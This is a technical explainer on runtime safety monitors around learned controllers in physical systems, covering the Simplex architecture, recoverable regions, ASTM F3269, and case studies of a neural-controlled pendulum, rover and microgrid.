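# Runtime safety checks around learned controllers in real-time physical systems

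## The control loop, the learned controller and the layers below it

Runtime assurance means monitoring a machine while it runs and intervening before it comes to harm. Engineers use it when they cannot prove in advance that a controller is safe. Today that is usually a learned controller, such as a neural network trained to fly an aircraft or steer a car. Engineers put further layers between this controller and the plant (the physical system under control). Most of these layers are simpler programs that check commands or watch the plant, and they can change a command or take over. The learned controller sits at the top of the stack and the plant at the bottom, so each layer checks the output of the layer above.

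### The loop and its deadline

A controller works in a loop. Sensors measure the plant, a computer calculates a command from the measurements, and an actuator such as a motor or a brake carries it out. Engineers call the fixed time between commands the control period.

Every command is based on an earlier measurement, so a late command can do as much damage as a wrong one. A car at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) covers two metres in a tenth of a second, so a steering command that was right for the measured position may be wrong for the present one. Delay is more harmful in plants that are inherently unstable. When a moving cart balances an upright stick, for example, a late correction may arrive after the stick has started to swing back, and then push it over.

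For this reason real-time engineers plan with the worst-case execution time, the longest a computation can take on the given hardware, not the average. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe each repeating task by its worst-case computation time C and its period T, and require it to finish before the period ends. C/T is then the largest share of processor time the task can use. If the shares of all tasks add up to less than a known threshold, and tasks with shorter periods get priority, every task meets its deadline. A safety check is one more such task, so its share counts toward the same total.

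### Why proof and testing fall short

Developers have a settled method for verifying ordinary flight software. Under the airborne software standard DO-178C, they must show that a program does what its requirements specify and nothing else. They write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercised, since untested code may contain a function nobody intended. In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a presentation from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, Cofer (2020) explains that this method fails for a learned component because nothing in its source code traces back to a design intention. A network's code is little more than multiplication and addition, and a single run exercises nearly all of it. The network's behaviour depends on numbers set by training rather than written by a developer.

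More testing is not a practical way to show that a learned controller meets aviation's safety standard. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the commercial threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure as one in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a controller fails less often than that, a tester would need roughly three billion hours without a failure, and retraining the network would restart the count. Simulators accumulate hours faster, but the results then depend on the quality of the simulator and the choice of scenarios. The usual test scores for networks are even weaker evidence. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests of model accuracy, input variety or neuron coverage reveal little about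 the safety of the whole system. An accuracy figure, for instance, does not show whether errors occur singly or ten in a row.

Mathematical proofs about networks have progressed, but they do not yet cover most controllers of practical interest. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call the problem open. On image classifiers trained specifically for provable robustness, the winning tool hit its 1,000-second limit on 2,994 of 60,000 checks, though each check tested only whether a tiny change to one image could alter the network's answer. Proofs about the network and plant together are harder still. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write that current solvers do not yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of autonomy applications. According to *Vancomycert*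 (2026), tools that follow the closed loop step by step cover only a finite time because their approximation errors compound.

### The Simplex architecture

The standard way around this difficulty comes from earlier work on making factory software safe to update, done in the 1990s by Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They describe a plant whose line manager refused a proven process improvement because the last attempt to modify the control code had brought the process down. The conventional safeguard, running copies of a program on several computers and taking the majority answer, did not make updates safe. If engineers upgrade one computer of three, the other two outvote it and the improvement has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new version has a bug, those two outvote the third and the system uses the faulty answer.

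They solved this by letting the controllers disagree and judging them by their effect on the plant. They sorted the plant's states into operational states, mishap states in which damage occurs, and hazardous states in between. A new controller may behave in any way as long as the plant stays in the operational states. In the three-computer version, one computer leads and the other two monitor the plant. The team proved that the monitoring computers replace a misbehaving leader within twice the longest sampling period in use, counted from when the violation becomes detectable. For a public demonstration, they balanced an inverted pendulum with a personal computer and invited audience members to rewrite the control software while it ran, even if they introduced bugs. They report that these changes could improve control but not make it worse.

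The Simplex design has settled into a form with three parts: an unverified controller that performs well, a backup controller simple enough to trust, and switching logic that decides which controller's command reaches the plant. In a later position paper, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha sums up the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity" and illustrates it with two sorting programs, a fast one that nobody can verify and a slow one (bubble sort) that has been verified. A small verified wrapper lets the fast program rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter items, then checks in one pass that the output is in order. If the output is wrong or a timer runs out, the slow program sorts the list instead. The result is correct whatever the fast program does, and the sort is usually quick.

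Unlike the output in the sorting example, a single steering command to a physical plant can't always be judged correct or incorrect. Sha instead asks an easier question, which is whether the command would leave the plant in a state that the backup controller can manage. He sees the same idea in the Boeing 777, which has an elaborate normal flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The aircraft should fly under the normal controller only where the secondary one could keep it stable.

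The 1995 report already uses the name Simplex, though some histories of the field date it to 1998. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, credit the name to a conference paper from that year. They trace "run time assurance", the wider term for such designs, to a 2013 study at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. In their 2026 research agenda for machines that contain large language or vision models, Zheng and colleagues still make Simplex the bottom layer.

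### A braking car: the recoverable region

Simplex must switch controllers while the backup can still prevent a safety violation, so checking whether the safety requirement currently holds is not enough. Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a car driving straight at a wall, where the requirement is that the car does not touch the wall. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour still meets that requirement, but it can no longer stop in time.

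Suppose the brakes act instantly and can slow the car by 8 metres per second every second. The car then needs v²/(2 × 8) metres to stop from speed v, which is 25 metres at 20 metres per second. If it is travelling at that speed with 26 metres left, full braking stops it before the wall. With only 24 metres left, the car still meets the requirement and will keep meeting it for another two seconds under full braking, but it will hit the wall at 4 metres per second or faster whatever any controller does.

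The useful boundary is therefore the line where the remaining distance d equals the stopping distance, v²/16. The states with d ≥ v²/16 form the recoverable region, from which the backup controller, here full braking, can still keep the plant safe. While the car brakes at full force, the remaining distance and the stopping distance both shrink at a rate equal to the car's speed, so a car that starts with a metre to spare still has a metre to spare when it stops. A set of states that the plant never leaves once inside, under a given controller, is called an invariant set. The recoverable region is invariant under full braking, so if the car is inside it when braking starts, it stays safe at all later times.

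The region depends on both the backup controller and the plant. If a wet road halves the braking force, the stopping distance from the same speed rises from 25 metres to 50, and a switching rule still set for 25 will act too late. Hobbs and colleagues make the general point that guarantees derived from a model no longer hold when the real machine deviates significantly from it.

The region has a formula for a car near a wall, but usually not for an aircraft near mountains. Without a formula, engineers have two options. They can compute an invariant set beforehand and store it, proving its invariance with a tool such as a barrier certificate, a function whose value shows that the plant cannot cross the set's edge. The runtime check then takes very little computation, but computing the set becomes intractable for plants with many variables, and the stored set is often much smaller than the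 true region, so the backup takes over more often than necessary. Or they can simulate the backup manoeuvre in every control period and test whether it ends in a state known to be safe, at rest for a car, or in a clear holding circle for an aeroplane that cannot stop. This copes with new surroundings, but it uses computing time during operation, and sensor noise makes the forecast less accurate as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes hybrids that keep a stored region and extend the computation only when a one-step prediction leaves it, and others that fall back on a stored safe plan if the check times out.

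### Switching, filtering and latching

Suppose the car is now 27.5 metres from the wall, still travelling at 20 metres per second, and the control period is a tenth of a second. The learned controller commands an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared. One period later, the car would need about 25.8 metres to stop, but only 25.5 metres would remain. The layer below must reject the command, and it can do so in more than one way.

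A switch replaces the command with the backup controller's, which is full braking. A safety filter changes the command as little as it can. Here it would cut the acceleration from 3 to about 1.9, the highest value that leaves the car recoverable at the next step. But a tenth of a second later, the car is at the edge of the recoverable region and full braking is the only safe command left. Practical filters start restricting the command further from the edge, so the ride is gentler. They also need more computation, typically to solve a small optimisation problem in every period.

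A plain switch returns control to the learned controller as soon as the plant is clear of the boundary. The learned controller may then steer back towards the boundary, causing chatter, a rapid alternation between the two controllers that wears out actuators and alarms passengers. Hobbs and colleagues treat chatter as a fault of switching and smoothness as the advantage of filters. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* lists chatter among the drawbacks of filters and recommends Simplex for computers with little power to spare, so the choice between switching and filtering is less settled than either account suggests.

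One solution is to latch the takeover, so that it holds until a separate release condition is met, such as a fixed time passing or a human operator looking into the problem. The best-known example, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on American F-16 fighters, takes over from a human pilot rather than a learned controller. It predicts where a recovery manoeuvre would take the aircraft. If that path would meet the terrain, it rolls the wings level, pulls up, and keeps control until the flight path is clear. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before the system recovered it, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

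Its designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering, because they were worried about unnecessary interventions. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, leaving them with no protection from it at all. So the designers had pilots fly towards the ground and start a recovery when they were no longer willing to continue. From those runs they decided that the automatic manoeuvre should begin with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, by which time an alert pilot would already have acted. Not every machine needs this balance. Hobbs and colleagues point out that lift doors should reopen at the slightest doubt, since a false alarm there does little harm and a missed hazard may crush somebody.

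### What a layer can check

In the car example, the safety check evaluates a command by predicting its effect on the plant. Other checks examine other parts of the loop and fail in different ways.

Monitoring only the plant's state is the most general check. It can detect an aircraft drifting towards the edge of the runway whether the cause is a bad network, a broken cable or a gust of wind. But it can't detect the drift until it has begun, so it leaves the least time to respond. Commands can be checked before the plant has moved. The simplest version only compares the command with fixed limits, so it can miss a steering angle that is well within limits but points the car at a wall. A better version needs a model of the plant, and errors in the model can make the check wrong.

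A monitor can also act earlier in the loop by checking the learned controller's inputs. Cofer describes a network that estimated an aircraft's position on a runway from camera images. The team deliberately trained one version only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. One monitor detected unfamiliar images by comparing them with the training data. The network can still be right about an unfamiliar image, so halting the aircraft for every one would cause unnecessary stops. The team instead used this monitor to help decide when the aircraft could resume normal speed after an intervention. Other monitors triggered the interventions, measuring the sideways error by satellite navigation, conventional image processing or inertial sensors. They could slow the aircraft before halting it, which shortens the stopping distance and gives every estimate time to improve.

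The simplest check tests only whether a message arrived on time, regardless of its content. Components send a regular "heartbeat" signal, and if one fails to arrive, the layer below assumes the sender has failed. Sha's timer on the fast sorting program works the same way. A timing check catches a crashed or overloaded controller at once, but it can't detect wrong output that arrives on time.

### ASTM F3269 and what a stack needs

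Aviation has written this arrangement down. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually cited by its number F3269, comes from an international standards body and covers mainly unmanned aircraft. The first edition appeared in 2017. It calls the learned or otherwise unverified part the complex function and surrounds it with four trusted components:

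- an input manager, which tests incoming data for sense and consistency (a compass heading of 400 degrees does not get through)
- a safety monitor, which watches the aircraft, the complex function's output, or both
- a switch, which passes on exactly one command source at any time
- one or more recovery functions, the standard's name for backup controllers

The monitor works with two limits. The outer limit, called the predefined bounds, is the edge of safe operation, and crossing it means the whole arrangement has failed. The inner limit is the trigger threshold, where a recovery function takes over. In the car example, the outer limit is the wall, and the inner limit is the stopping distance plus a margin. The designer has to leave a gap between the limits that allows for all the time from the sensor reading, through detection and switching, to the end of the recovery. The standard leaves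 the figures to the designer.

The standard also requires a map of the conditions in which the protection works. D_M is the set of operating conditions in which at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour, and D_RF is the set in which at least one recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. The system's coverage is their intersection, D_M ∩ D_RF. A car with good brakes but a camera blinded by fog is outside that coverage. The standard forbids using the system outside its coverage, so this rule depends on the map being correct.

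The lower layers of such a stack need to be simpler than the ones above, because safety must be proved for them instead of for the learned controller. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that if a function is critical enough to require the highest level of design assurance, the components that bound it must meet that level, even though the function itself need not. The designer can then retrain or replace the learned controller without repeating the proof. ASTM adds that runtime assurance does not excuse a badly designed complex function. This is reasonable, because a poor one would constantly trigger the backup.

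The layers also need to be separate. Sha and colleagues ran new software in its own region of memory so that it could not overwrite the safety program. They also gave the safety program higher priority so that a runaway calculation in the new software could not take all the processor time. Separation matters for data as well. Auto GCAS checks the integrity of its data because a failed navigation unit could otherwise cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground.

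A lower layer must also be able to act without help from above. The recovery function in F3269 accepts only data that the input manager has validated, and its command must be ready when it is selected. If it had to wait for a calculation or plan from the learned controller, it would fail in the situation it is meant to handle. Larger machines repeat this pattern at several levels. Hobbs and colleagues show an unmanned aircraft with separate, nested monitors and backups for its stability, guidance, route and mission.

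Simplicity is the hardest of these demands to meet. Cofer asks whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network they guard. They could on the runway, because satellite navigation measures the sideways error without using images. A driverless car that must notice a child stepping out between parked vans has no second instrument that gives the answer directly.

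## An inverted pendulum with a neural controller on a partitioned chip

A pendulum balanced upright is much easier to monitor than a car in traffic, because two angle sensors supply everything a safety check needs. A group at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa has built a complete Simplex system for an inverted pendulum, with a neural network as the learned controller. In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) describe the system in enough detail to trace a command from the network to the motor, and they acknowledge two places where the safety argument is incomplete.

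The physical system is a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm and a pole pivots freely at the arm's end. The controller keeps the pole upright by turning the arm. The system's state consists of the angles of the arm and the pole and how fast each angle is changing. The safety requirement is to keep the pole balanced. A car can be safe once it has stopped, but this pole falls if the motor stops, so the backup controller has to keep balancing it.

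The network is tiny, with 769 trained parameters. It passes the four state values through 128 neurons to produce one motor command. An evolutionary algorithm trained it in simulation over 250 generations of 50 candidate networks. The algorithm rewarded candidates for every 4-millisecond step in which the pole stayed within 20 degrees of upright and the arm within 45 degrees of its start. The candidates also learned to recover from small disturbances because training included random pushes.

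The paper acknowledges that this task doesn't require a neural network. A simple linear controller can balance the pole, and the backup controller is of that type. Stability can also be proved for some neural networks of this kind. *Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller* (2025) gives a proof for a two-wheeled balancing robot, valid near the upright position. The pendulum is useful because it moves fast, which leaves the safety layers little time to respond.

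### Two operating systems on one chip

The network runs under Linux, inside a standard deep-learning framework. Its commands may be wrong, and they may be late, because Linux and deep-learning software are designed for good average speed and don't guarantee a maximum delay. The code is also large and depends on many outside libraries, which gives intruders more to attack. Some designers put such software on a separate computer, but small machines often can't spare the space, weight and power for one.

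Nesti and colleagues instead divide a single chip with a hypervisor, a small program that runs directly on the hardware and gives each operating system its own share of it. Linux gets three processor cores and 2 gigabytes of memory. A fourth core and 256 megabytes go to a small real-time operating system, which runs the monitor, the backup controller and the switching logic. Only the real-time system has direct access to the angle sensors and the motor. It writes the current state to one communication port and reads the network's command from another. Each port holds only the latest message, so old commands cannot queue up.

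In the 1990s, Sha's group gave new software its own region of memory, and the hypervisor does the same for a whole operating system, Linux. If Linux crashes, the monitor and the backup keep running on their own core. Programs on different cores can still slow each other down by competing for cache and memory, so the hypervisor also partitions the cache and reserves memory bandwidth both for Linux and for the monitor and backup.

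If the mailbox holds no fresh command because Linux is late or has crashed, the monitor switches to the backup. An intruder who controlled Linux could send any command through the mailbox, but could not reach the motor directly or alter the backup. The monitor's decision depends on the state of the pendulum, so it responds to a malicious command as it would to a mistaken one. The hypervisor can also check Linux for abnormal execution and, if it finds any, shut Linux down and restore a clean copy.

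Most of this protection is part of the design but has not been demonstrated in published tests. In the illustrated pendulum experiment, someone pushes the pole hard, the network fails to recover, the backup brings the pole back, and the network resumes control. The paper describes no trial in which Linux crashed, missed a deadline or came under attack, and it does not cover the details of the hypervisor's security functions. Three of the seven authors have a financial interest in Accelerat, which makes the hypervisor, so an independent test would be valuable. A fault in the shared chip or hypervisor could also disable the network and the backup together.

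### Turning the recoverable region into one number

The region of attraction of a controller is the set of states from which it eventually brings the plant back to balance. For the backup controller, this is the recoverable region. It can't include every state, because the motor isn't strong enough to recover a pole that has fallen too far. Its exact shape has no formula, so engineers look for a simpler shape inside it, usually an ellipsoid.

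The ellipsoid comes from a way of measuring distance from balance that always shrinks under the backup. Let x be the four state numbers, measured from the balanced position. The backup's command is a weighted sum of these numbers, so near balance the state changes at a rate of about Ax, where A is a fixed matrix. Now define V = x'Px, where x' is x written as a row and P is a symmetric matrix chosen so that V is positive everywhere except at balance. The rate of change of V is then x'(A'P + PA)x. If P satisfies

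A'P + PA = −Q

for some matrix Q that is positive in the same sense, V changes at the rate −x'Qx, which is negative everywhere except at balance. Shen and Wang (2025), in *Emergency-Brake Simplex*, spell out the consequence. A state that starts on the surface of an ellipsoid of constant V can never get outside it, because V would have to rise. The ellipsoid is therefore an invariant set under the backup. Engineers call V a Lyapunov function and the equation for P the Lyapunov equation.

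If the plant were exactly linear, this would hold for an ellipsoid of any size. In the real pendulum, gravity's effect depends on the sine of the tilt and the motor voltage is limited, so the argument fails beyond some distance. Nesti's team used Seto and Sha's 1999 method to find the largest ellipsoid that fits, and scaled P so that its surface is at V = 1. While V is below 1, the backup should be able to recover the pole.

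Consider a made-up example with only two state numbers. Let a be the pole's tilt in degrees, r the rate at which the tilt is growing in degrees per second, and V = (a/10)² + (a/10)(r/50) + (r/50)². A pole leaning 6 degrees and falling further at 30 degrees per second has V = 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.36 = 1.08, which is outside the ellipsoid. If the pole leans 6 degrees but is swinging back at 30 degrees per second, the middle term is negative and V is only 0.36. A limit on tilt alone would not distinguish these two states.

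Computing x'Px for the real pendulum takes 20 multiplications. The result, called an instability index in the paper, depends on the plant and the backup controller but not on the network.

An ellipsoid must also exclude states that are forbidden for other reasons, such as those in which the arm would hit something. This becomes difficult if an obstacle appears while the machine is running. Shen and Wang move the target position that the backup steers towards, which moves and resizes the ellipsoid. In their simulations, this found a safe target within 1.5 seconds in about 49 per cent of cases, while redesigning the controller at runtime never succeeded in that time.

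### Leaving at 1, returning at 0.1

The monitor switches control to the backup when the index reaches 1, but returns it to the network only when the index has dropped below 0.1. With a single threshold at 1, a faulty network could cause control to switch back and forth every few milliseconds, and neither controller would control the pole long enough to settle it.

Since V grows with the square of the distance from balance, the surface at 0.1 is √0.1, or about 0.32, of the way to the edge in every direction. The network therefore resumes control with roughly two thirds of the distance to the edge remaining. Between 0.1 and 1, the network is in control if the state has been drifting outwards, and the backup is in control if the state is recovering from a takeover. This dependence on past states is called hysteresis, and thermostats use it to avoid switching a boiler on and off at every tiny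 change in temperature.

The start-up sequence follows the same rule. A separate controller swings the hanging pole up until the state enters the ellipsoid. The backup controller then steadies the pole, and the network takes over only below 0.1.

The value of 0.1 was chosen by trial. A lower value would give the network more room after each handover but keep the backup in control for longer. The gap limits only how quickly the controllers alternate. The published switching rule does not count takeovers, so a network that always destabilised the pole would regain control each time the backup had settled it.

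### Twenty-four microseconds to spare

On the real-time side, the monitor runs every 2 milliseconds and has the highest priority. The control task runs every 4 milliseconds. It reads the sensors, sends the state to Linux, computes the backup's command, collects the network's command and passes one of the two to the motor. The backup's command is therefore ready in every period, whether or not the monitor selects it. Two slower tasks, one of which sends data to a logging computer, run at lower priority.

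Nesti and colleagues timed the main steps over 10,000 samples:

| Step | Shortest (microseconds) | Longest (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Read the sensors | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Send the state to the network | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| Read the network's command | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Compute the instability index | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Run the switching logic | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| Full path through Linux and the network | 288.6 | 3,975.7 |

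The index and the switching logic together take at most about 3.5 microseconds, less than 0.2 per cent of the monitor's 2-millisecond period. The full path through the network takes up to 3,976 of the 4,000 microseconds available, nearly 14 times its minimum. The network needs only 640 multiplications and the mailboxes take a few microseconds, so most of the variation probably comes from Linux.

The authors point out that the longest measured time is still within the control period. But the worst-case execution time could be longer than the measured maximum, and 10,000 samples at one per period cover only 40 seconds of operation. If delays are independent, seeing no late outputs in 10,000 samples is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to three in every 10,000. At 250 commands a second, that upper rate would mean one late command about every 13 seconds.

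A late command need not endanger the pendulum, because the monitor can detect the missing message and use the backup's command, although the network then controls the pendulum less often. The steps on the real-time side do need a firm time limit, and their measured maxima add up to about 13 microseconds of the 4,000 available. These are also measurements, so the true maxima could be higher, but they would have to be several hundred times higher to threaten the deadline.

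### The missing prediction and the sampled boundary

The monitor checks the pendulum's current state but doesn't account for what the network's next command will do to it. Suppose the index is 0.98 and the network commands full power in the wrong direction. By the next measurement, the state may be outside the ellipsoid, and perhaps outside the true region of attraction, in which case the backup would take over too late to recover the pendulum. According to the paper itself, a guarantee requires the monitor to predict the state one step ahead and check that prediction.

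They left this prediction out, saying that time and resources were tightly limited, that the ellipsoid has a large safety margin, and that the problem never occurred in their experiments. The argument about time is hard to reconcile with their measurements. With a linear model, a one-step prediction takes 20 multiplications, the same number as the index, which they computed in under half a microsecond. A more accurate model would take longer, but that core has a lot of unused time.

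The argument from the margin is better. If the true region extends beyond the ellipsoid by more than the pendulum can travel before the backup acts, checking the present state is enough. The team could test this by simulating the pendulum from every part of the ellipsoid's surface, with the motor at full power in the worst direction for as long as detection and switching take, and then checking that the backup still recovers. They do not report such a calculation. Switching at an index somewhat below 1 would also widen the margin.

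Longer predictions take much more computation. *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* (2016) describes a method for calculating, while the plant runs, every state the plant could soon reach. For an inverted pendulum with a limited motor, the method more than doubled the verifiable region compared with an earlier approach, and it ran on small embedded processors. But a version with a guaranteed time limit, in *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design*, needed at least 32.9 milliseconds on a microcontroller. That is eight of the pendulum's control periods, though the chips were different.

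The other weakness is the ellipsoid itself. To check that it lies inside the true region of attraction, the team simulated the backup from a grid of points on the surface, varying the model's physical parameters by 5 per cent. The backup recovered from every point. Testing only the surface makes sense, because a pole that starts inside the ellipsoid must cross the surface to fall. But the test does not cover the points between the samples, or model errors that changing the parameters cannot represent. The team acknowledges that sampling gives no absolute guarantee.

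A full proof would also have had a drawback, because the region it covers may be too small to be useful to a monitor. Fici, Wahby and colleagues (2026), in *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator*, proved an ellipsoidal region of attraction for a two-wheeled balancing robot with a linear controller, and described it as very small. According to Fici and Ducard (2026), in *Implicit Predecessor-Based Region of Attraction Estimation and Robust Invariance Analysis*, it fits inside a ball of radius 0.027, so it contains no state in which the robot leans more than 1.6 degrees. Sampling suggested that the true region is far larger. Of 5,000 simulated starts with tilts of up to 86 degrees, 58 per cent ended up inside the proved ellipsoid. A monitor that relied only on the proved set would take control from the network at almost every wobble.

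Fici and Ducard extended the proof by counting a state as safe if a simulation of the controller brings it into the proved ellipsoid within 1,500 steps, or 15 seconds. In two trials on the real robot, this test correctly distinguished a recovery from a fall. But it is much slower than computing x'Px, and it relies on the model being accurate. Their separate proof for a disturbed robot covers only the small ellipsoid and disturbances of less than a millionth of a volt, on motors that receive up to 2.2 volts. The real robot recovered from pulses of up to 1.4 volts.

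Some of the difficulty comes from the proof methods rather than the controllers. On a simulated pendulum, *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) reports a verified region 67.5 times the volume of a standard baseline's, obtained by training only the function used in the proof. Training the controller as well raised the figure to 78.1. Methods like these might give Nesti's monitor an ellipsoid that is both proved and large enough to use.

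### A rover with distance zones

The Pisa team also put the design on a small rover that drives itself along a corridor about 20 metres long, with two turns and a few obstacles. The learned controller is again a small network trained in simulation. A lidar, which measures range with laser pulses, gives it the distances straight ahead and at 45 degrees to each side, and the network outputs a speed and a rate of turn. A camera on the Linux side serves only to detect the printed code that marks the finish.

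The rover can stop safely, so its monitor needs no region of attraction. The monitor compares the three distances with three zones. If an object is in the outermost zone, the backup caps the rover's speed at 1.5 metres per second, and in the middle zone it caps the speed at 1 metre per second. If an object is in the innermost zone, the backup stops the rover until a human operator approves a restart. If all zones are clear, the network's command passes unchanged. The team set these limits by experiment because the wheels slide on the corridor floor and the braking distance is hard to calculate.

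To test the forward zones, the team drove the rover at a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 metres per second, and the zones slowed it in time. They also threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover. The monitor triggered a stop within one lidar period (100 milliseconds). A rover moving at 1 metre per second travels 10 centimetres in that time. The team recorded no false alarms and no missed hazards.

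They made the side zones smaller because the corridor is only about two metres wide and larger zones would have stopped the rover constantly. They justify this partly by noting that the network's final layer cannot command more than 1 metre per second, but this makes the safety layer depend on a property of the component it is meant to check.

The simulated cyber-attack removed that property. The team used the internet connection on the Linux side to double the network's commands, so that they could reach 2 metres per second. The rover began to weave along the straight section, probably because the network had never trained at such speeds, and it entered the zones there and in both turns. The monitor capped its speed each time, and the rover reached the finish without an emergency stop. This is good evidence that the zones can restrain a network that drives too fast, but weaker evidence about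 intrusions, because the team had built the speed multiplier into the software themselves and acknowledge that it may not count as a proper attack. They also do not report a test of the side zones at the rover's full speed.

The monitor would not protect against a faulty lidar, because it uses the same three distances as the network. If the lidar reported a wall as farther away than it was, the network might drive towards it and the monitor would not intervene. The paper recommends a separate check for sensor faults but does not implement one.

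Timing is less of a problem on the rover than on the pendulum. More than 99 per cent of messages made the round trip between the two sides in 10 microseconds or less, and all 3,000 measured cycles finished within the 100 milliseconds allowed. But the rover's safe side is more complex. The team needed existing drivers for the lidar and the motors, so it also runs Linux, in a stripped-down version without internet access, together with the robotics framework ROS2. The team reports that ROS2 sometimes behaved unexpectedly, probably because of its intricate code. The layer that guards the rover's motors therefore contains some of the same kind of software that the hypervisor kept away from the motors on the pendulum.

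## A neural controller for a microgrid, checked by a barrier certificate

The pendulum's monitor checked only the present state, not what the network's next command would do. A group at Stony Brook University in New York has built switching logic that predicts the effect of the next command. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) applies this design to a microgrid, a small power network that can run connected to the main grid or on its own. The group now calls the design Bb-Simplex, short for barrier-based Simplex.

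The microgrid has solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. The panels produce direct current, which an inverter converts to alternating current, and the learned controller regulates the inverter's output voltage. The target is 480 volts, and any voltage more than 3 per cent away from it (below 465.6 or above 494.4 volts) counts as unsafe.

The backup is a droop controller, a conventional design that adjusts voltage and frequency in proportion to the difference between an inverter's target power and its actual power. The learned controller is a neural network with four hidden layers of 128 neurons. It takes the same two current measurements as the backup and produces the same two outputs. The team trained it over a million simulated steps by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the network to raise its score. The network lost 1,000 points for a command that would trigger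 a switch to the backup and gained 100 for a voltage close to the target.

The network performs better than the backup, a droop controller. With only the solar panels connected, the network brought the voltage to within one volt of the target in 67.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 102.3 for the droop controller. With all three sources connected, the averages were 81.1 and 115.7 milliseconds. The switching logic did not intervene in any of the 100 runs for each set of sources.

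### What a barrier certificate proves

A barrier certificate is a function h of the plant's state that is negative in every unsafe state and cannot fall from positive to negative while the backup is in control. Write f(x, u) for the rate at which the state x changes under a command u, and b(x) for the backup's command. The proof needs two conditions:

h(x) < 0 for every unsafe state x

∇h(x) · f(x, b(x)) + σ(h(x)) ≥ 0 for every state x

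∇h is the slope of h in each direction, so the first term of the second condition is the rate at which h changes under the backup. The function σ increases with h and is zero when h is zero. A simple choice is a positive constant times h. Far from the edge, h may therefore fall fast, but the permitted rate of fall shrinks to zero as h does, so a state with h above zero never crosses to the other side under the backup. The set of states with h above zero is thus invariant under the backup, and it contains no unsafe states, so it lies inside the recoverable region.

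Damare and colleagues also write that h must be at least zero in every safe state. Taken literally, this would mean that the backup can recover from every safe state, which was not true of the car near the wall. Their proof does not use this condition, and the certificates they plot are ellipses that lie between straight voltage limits and leave out some safe states.

A one-dimensional example shows the conditions at work. Let x be the voltage's deviation from its target in percentage points, with anything beyond 3 in either direction unsafe, and try h(x) = 9 − x². Suppose the backup reduces the deviation at a rate of one tenth of its size per control period, so that x changes at the rate −0.1x. The slope of h is −2x, so h changes at the rate (−2x)(−0.1x) = 0.2x², which is never negative. With σ(h) = 0.1h, the left side of the second condition is

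0.2x² + 0.1(9 − x²) = 0.9 + 0.1x²

This is positive for every x, so h is a barrier certificate.

The pendulum's ellipsoid is a special case, with h = 1 − V. Damare and colleagues start from such a Lyapunov function and then let an optimisation program enlarge the region and change its shape. The program looks for polynomials that it can write as sums of squares, because a sum of squares can never be negative. This works only if polynomials also describe the plant. A standard change of coordinates, which replaces the oscillating voltages and currents with steady values, puts the droop controller's equations in that form without any approximation. The resulting certificates have 41 terms for the solar panels alone, 67 with the diesel generator and 92 with the battery as well. (Control barrier functions, a related tool, can also work as safety filters, as in a flight test on the X-62A described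 later.)

### From the certificate to the switching condition

The certificate covers only the backup's commands, so before the network's command u reaches the inverter, the switching logic must establish that h will still be positive one control period later and that the backup could therefore take over then. An earlier design with barrier certificates did this by finding every state the plant could reach in that period, which takes a lot of computation. Damare and colleagues instead estimate the future value of h directly.

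Their estimate is a Taylor expansion, which extrapolates a quantity from its present value, its rate of change, the rate at which that rate changes, and so on. If η is the control period, the estimate is

ĥ(x, u) = h + h′η + h″η²/2 + … + h⁽ⁿ⁾ηⁿ/n!

The plant model supplies all the derivatives for the command u. The team stopped at n = 4 when testing the switching condition.

The error from stopping there cannot exceed the largest possible size of the next term. The team computes this bound, λ(u), over all admissible states, meaning those with every variable within a fixed operating range. If ĥ − λ is positive, h will be positive at the end of the period.

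The bound holds only if the plant stays within the operating range for the whole period. To guarantee this, the team finds the fastest rate at which each variable could rise or fall anywhere in the range under the command u. Multiplied by η, these rates give the furthest the state can move in one period. Moving the limits of the range inwards by those distances produces a smaller set, A_r(u). A plant that starts a period in A_r(u) cannot leave the full range before the period ends. The complete rule is to switch to the backup if

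ĥ(x, u) − λ(u) ≤ 0, or x is not in A_r(u)

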